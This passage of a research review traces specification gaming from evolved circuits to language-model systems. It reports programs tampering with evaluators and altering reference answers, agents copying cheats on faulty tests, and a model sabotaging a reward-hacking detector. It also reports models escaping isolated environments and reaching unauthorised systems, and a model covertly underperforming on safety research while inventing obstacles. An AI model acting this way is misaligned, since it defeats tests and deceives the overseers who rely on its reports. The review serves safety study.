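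Robustness is one of the paper's five problems, so the omission is not due to a lack of interest in it. Amodei and colleagues drew instead on statistics and control theory, citing several works on how statistical models fail when the data change and others on control under uncertainty. Researchers in evolvable hardware continued to cite the older work. In 2021, Whitley and colleagues cited Thompson's five-chip experiment, his earlier findings on how circuits depend on their surroundings, and the mixtrinsic proposal.

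The pattern supports the hypothesis, as does the opening paragraph of the 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, which mentions the radio. But one reference list is a small sample, and it shows only what its authors cited. They may have read the robustness papers and had no use for them in a broad survey. Some of the work on robustness did spread, since Lehman's chapter discusses robots that cross the reality gap, but that chapter was written mainly for evolutionary researchers, who had less need to be introduced to it. A stronger test would count citations of both kinds of paper across a large sample of the safety literature.

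### Why the FPGA work faded

Another possible reason the methods did not spread to AI safety is that few people still used them. By 2016, researchers had almost stopped evolving circuits directly from the configuration bits of an FPGA, and they disagree about why.

According to Whitley and colleagues, a 2018 review by Pauline Haddow and Andy Tyrrell emphasised technical limits. The experiments were hard to scale up to larger circuits, and testing each candidate took too long. Researchers who accepted this moved to more abstract methods, such as evolving the connections between ready-made blocks, or built other platforms.

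Whitley and colleagues blame the withdrawal of the XC6200 series and the secrecy of later configuration formats, which manufacturers often encrypted. They see no evidence that the research had reached a dead end. Work on other kinds of evolvable hardware continued with less publicity, and researchers at Sussex evolved robot controllers on an array of reconfigurable transistors. But such devices were never as widely available as FPGAs.

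A usable format became available again in 2015, when engineers at a hackers' congress in Hamburg, Germany, presented the complete format of the iCE40, a cheap FPGA made by Lattice. They had worked it out for unrelated reasons. Whitley and colleagues used this chip for their revival.

Their experience partly supports the other side. Loading each candidate took about 3.5 seconds, which they call by far their most limiting obstacle. The chip's configuration was also too large to search, so they had to restrict each block to nearby connections, two inputs and one logic function. Each of the 96 blocks they used has 864 configuration bits, for a total of 82,944, about 46 times Thompson's 1,800.

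They also say that Thompson's chip loaded at a similar speed, but Thompson's paper describes the loading time as negligible compared with the five seconds needed to test each candidate. At 3.5 seconds each, loading would have added ten days to Thompson's run of 250,000 evaluations.

If Thompson is right, the two explanations overlap. The XC6200 was quick to load as well as openly documented, so its withdrawal made slow evaluation a worse problem. But the withdrawal can't explain all of the difficulty, because most of Thompson's own testing time went on playing the tones, and a larger circuit would have needed a longer string on any chip. The openness of the format matters more for small experiments like Thompson's, which were feasible in 1996 and became impossible for most laboratories soon afterwards, though stories about them continued to spread.

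## Evidence from current AI systems

Few researchers still evolve circuits directly on FPGAs, but evolutionary search has returned as a way to write computer programs. A language model replaces random mutation by reading a promising program and writing an altered version. Among current AI systems, these searches are the closest descendants of the 1990s experiments. Dharna and colleagues describe such methods as inspired by genetic programming, which Koza's group used to evolve filters.

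### Evolution with a language model

In one of these systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that runs and scores every new program. A run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments.

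Exploits were a frequent cause of failure. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but its programs could still make the function give wrong results. One program redefined a basic operation that the function used, and others returned a type of data that the function was not written to handle. A mathematician said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating".

Before a run, a language model called the critique agent checked the set-up for known weaknesses. The AlphaEvolve team had encountered many of these during development and listed them in the agent's instructions. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, the agent was good at catching common exploits before the search began, but new ones still emerged during the runs. The mathematicians dealt with these by trial and error. They often started with a short run, watched it, changed the set-up and only later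 began runs lasting several days.

Weimer had made a similar recommendation for program repair, which was to ask whether an empty program or an infinite loop could pass each test. Both methods base their checks on past failures, so they are weakest against new kinds of exploit. Bäuerle and colleagues say that reward hacking is common in evolutionary systems but cite no work on evolvable hardware or artificial life. Much of their knowledge came from their own laboratory. Alexander Novikov, a co-author, had worked on AlphaEvolve and its predecessor, FunSearch.

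The study does not give the share of experiments that ended in an exploit, or compare runs with and without the critique agent. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools are effective.

One mathematician faced the same choice as Thompson, between a strict score and one that rewards partial progress. The problem was to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in many dimensions) as possible. A plain count of hyperplanes changes only in whole steps, so the score did not show whether a solution with six was close to one with five. The AlphaEvolve team suggested giving credit to five hyperplanes that sliced almost all the edges. The mathematician pointed out that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them, so partial credit might lead the search to solutions for the wrong problem. The team then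 proposed a heavy penalty for missed edges, which would let the search explore incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

FunSearch had already produced programs that interfered with their own evaluation. Its main task was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote programs that gave each point a priority, and an evaluator used the priorities to build a set and check it. Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that some programs manipulated their own inputs and others returned values that the scoring code mishandled. One program found the stored reference answer and altered it to make the task easier.

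This closely resembles the case of the GenProg program that deleted the file of correct outputs. Both cases show that researchers need to protect the scoring system as well as the formula. Novikov suspects that evolving executable code is particularly prone to reward hacking. A program can act on the computer that runs it, much as Layzell's circuits could make use of the room around them, whereas a list of numbers can affect the score only through the way the evaluator reads it.

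Another advantage of evolving code rather than circuits is that people can read the result. The FunSearch researchers noticed that one successful program used only the remainder when each grid position was divided by four, so it gave equal priority to points that differed only by certain rotations of their coordinates. They guessed that larger solutions with this symmetry existed and restricted the search to them. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound for cap sets. Thompson and Layzell had also inspected their circuit directly, but found nothing they could use to improve the search.

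A language model used as an evaluator is another part of the system that a candidate can exploit. Pourcel and colleagues built ACES, which generates programming puzzles and sorts them into categories with MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found the elbow-walking robot. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code did not need, and the second included those skills in its labels. As a result, most of the categories filled with simple, irrelevant code. Pourcel and colleagues solved the problem by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

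Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues had similar trouble with Rainbow Teaming, which also uses MAP-Elites. The method searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can correct the weakness. The first version scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. Some prompts were so unlike ordinary text that the classifier marked safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares answers, which proved harder to exploit. Both repairs changed how the judge worked or what information it received, as visual cues had done for the people judging the simulated gripper.

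Dharna and colleagues explicitly link all three cases to the older work by including them in their sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues. This does not show that the people who built these systems had the older cases in mind.

### Counting exploits in reasoning models

Controlled experiments can measure how often a model exploits the way it is scored on chosen tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model could score well by doing something its users would not want. They focused on reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

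Five of the settings involve no programming. In one, the model is a sales assistant that can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, it chooses between a correct answer and a wrong one that the grader is said to prefer. The programming settings include a problem with one incorrect test and a set of short tasks, one of which has no description. The checking program for these tasks checks only the answer's format, so a model can pass by making up an answer.

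Some exploits can be detected only by comparing a model's behaviour under different conditions. A customer service model that has to share a rating link can get better ratings by leaving it out when the customer is angry, but it might also leave it out by mistake. The researchers measured how often the model omitted the link with angry customers and subtracted the rate for friendly ones. A model that omitted it in 30% of angry conversations and 10% of friendly ones would score 20%. Like unplugging Layzell's oscilloscope, this test changes one condition and checks whether the behaviour changes.

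Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. All of these models have newer successors, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models now in use.

The more lasting result is that models gamed their tasks more often after training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, in which developers had made the second model from the first through such training. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because the training had included many programming problems.

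Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings and so could not exploit them either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether the later models had learned specific exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. They mention that, according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code to fit particular tests partly because its training had rewarded this.

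Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which a more capable search found a fault that weaker ones had missed. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack, using a language model's judgements of progress as an extra reward. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier agents, but it did so by staying on the first level and eating something that causes hallucinations, which make every monster keep changing its appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program counted that as success. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same game without finding this route. Relying on patches is therefore risky, because a score that worked for one generation of systems may fail with the next.

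Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried two ways of discouraging exploits without retraining. The first allowed the model to skip a task or stop if it could not complete the work properly. When a task description was missing, this reduced the rate of gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well on the programming problems, and had no effect or slightly increased gaming in some models. The second explicitly forbade the specific exploit, which lowered the overall rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7. It eliminated nearly all gaming in the sales setting but much less in the programming ones.

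This kind of instruction has no counterpart in evolved hardware, because nobody could ask a circuit not to act as a radio. Like every earlier ban, it requires somebody to know the exploit already. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and expect such instructions to work less well in practice. They cite the 2020 article on specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues but not the collection by Lehman and colleagues, so their work draws on the evolved cases only indirectly.

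### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many AI systems now work in teams and can read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether one agent's exploit leads others to do the same. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

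The 17 experiments, each with a design and analysis fixed in advance, included 20,111 agents in total, counting each model session once per round. Most used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nobody to copy.

Vaid found that the cause was a single sentence telling teams that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. After Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The sentence drew attention to the score without changing the task or the rules.

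Vaid varied the number of cheats labelled as accepted in the record and measured the share of agents that then cheated. Cheating became much more common once the record contained such cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against drawing a general ranking from this result, because another team found that an earlier Claude model copied exploits far more often than an OpenAI model.

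Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. When the record showed that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was labeled as accepted.

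Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may signal that cheating is allowed, or it may supply working code for a test that honest code cannot pass. The labels had an effect even though the code was identical, which supports the first explanation, but models also frequently copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. The explanations could both apply, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

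The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours but no labels. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

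The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but about 21 of the other 191 agents (11%) cheated early on, so most of them must have had a source other than its direct influence. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty, which suggests that seeing teammates fail can also prompt cheating. The networks therefore show cheating spreading, but not from a single origin.

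Exploits also spread in evolutionary experiments, though by different means. A circuit that scored well left more copies, and after one GenProg program deleted the answer file, other programs got perfect scores without changing. Vaid's agents read about an exploit and then wrote their own version of it. The model was not trained during this process, so it did not change.

This also limits how long the effect lasts. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier been shown an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

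Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results do not show how often cheating begins or spreads in ordinary use. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This follows the older practice of distrusting the score and retesting under different conditions. Vaid cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the paper by Skalse and colleagues, which both mention the evolved radio, but does not cite Lehman's collection or Krakovna's.

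### Exploits that change other behaviour

Cheating can have more lasting effects when a model learns it in training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) report an experiment at Anthropic. They gave a language model information about ways to exploit programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks Anthropic had used to train its own products. They chose tasks with exploitable tests, and the model learned to exploit them, as they had expected.

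Unexpectedly, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals while reasoning about hiding its own. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of attempts.

Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Testing it only in conversation would have missed this, just as testing Thompson's circuit only at room temperature would have missed its failures at 43°C.

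As one remedy, the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This suggests that the wider harm came less from the exploit itself than from learning to do something the model represented as forbidden. Permission can also make exploits more likely, as Vaid found when a sentence about acceptance made agents more willing to cheat.

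Nothing like this happened with the evolved circuits. Layzell's radio was evolved for one task, and the next experiment began with new candidates, so its exploit could not affect later tasks. A language model uses the same network for programming, conversation and safety research, so training on one task can change its behaviour on all of them. It has also learned from human writing what cheating is and what sort of person cheats, whereas a circuit has no representation of what its designer wants.

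MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately supplied information about exploits and selected tasks on which the exploits worked, so their result shows that reward hacking in realistic training can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does when nobody has arranged the conditions. The result still gives developers less reason to tolerate small exploits. Sims could let a simulated creature fall over and then correct the scoring himself the next day, because the fault affected only that run. If a language model learns from a flawed test, correcting the test later may not remove the wider misbehaviour.

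### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on conversations.

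Recognising a test does not necessarily change behaviour. When Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find a sentence about pizza toppings hidden among unrelated documents, the model wrote that somebody might have inserted the sentence as a test, but still answered the question correctly. Dharna and colleagues compare this with the Avida organisms that stopped replicating in Ofria's test environment, and note that those organisms evaded a test without any readable reasoning. They conclude that researchers cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal that it is evading a test.

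Other experiments show that a model's behaviour can change when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes work with the testing organisation Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Training the o3 model against such actions reduced them from 13% to 0.4% of cases. But the researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

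Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to remarks about being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. This is stronger evidence than a remark in the model's reasoning, because the researchers changed the model's recognition of testing and observed the result. In their own eight settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but they treat this rate as a minimum for how often models recognised a test, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

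In Avida, selection produced the ability to recognise tests. It is less clear that it did so in language models, which can learn what tests look like by reading about them, without any reward for doing so. Selection could still strengthen this ability, because developers who keep the changes to training that improve test results will also keep changes that improve behaviour only in tests. The earlier experience with evolved systems gives a reason to expect this, but none of these language model studies measured it.

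### Incidents reported by laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of their own failures, which experimenters of the 1990s rarely did. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model that could work on a problem for a long time. During limited use by staff, the model took kinds of unwanted action that the pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. Ofria had likewise ended up monitoring organisms in the main population after separate tests proved inadequate.

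A more serious incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a previously unknown flaw in the software supplying program packages to an isolated environment gave OpenAI's models a way out. Like Layzell's oscilloscope, this software was part of the apparatus, not what OpenAI was trying to test, but the isolation depended on it. Unlike the radio, the models got past a barrier that people had deliberately built.

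OpenAI's account of the incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The review found three occasions when Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to other systems. Anthropic found these incidents only after OpenAI had described its own, which is good evidence for the value of reporting failures. Layzell's colleagues had no comparable way to learn how many other evolved circuits depended on the equipment around them.

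OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. The company held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls would increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20%. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident had made the controls more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it alone.

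The company also turned the incident into a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the systems it has permission to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, exceeded its permission 48% of the time, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

That looks like a successful repair, but evaluation awareness makes it harder to interpret. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being tested, although it wrote out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this limited what its own tests could show. A model that stays within its permissions only when it suspects a test would score 0%, the same as a model that always does.

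After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October 2026, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes the measures that followed. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to test the containment continually.

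Continual testing means assuming that a capable system will eventually exploit the apparatus, and looking for the weakness first. Thompson planned to vary temperature, voltage and chip because those were the conditions he knew about, but a model that attacks its surroundings can find conditions nobody has listed. For its wider approach, OpenAI looks to aviation and nuclear power, which had reasons to distrust their tests long before anyone evolved a circuit. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, follows their example in calling for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any such training continues.

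A containment test depends on the effort put into it, and another OpenAI report casts some doubt on that effort. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. After seeing it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, staff gave it matched programming tasks, presented either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

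Comparing matched tasks was the right way to detect this, because a low score alone would have looked like a lack of ability. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop in scores was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The gap between matched tasks grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

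The experiment did not involve testing containment, and Astra may put full effort into that work. But a report from a model that held back would look the same as one from a model that searched thoroughly and found few weaknesses. OpenAI could check by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the model finds, provided the model cannot tell which ones were planted.
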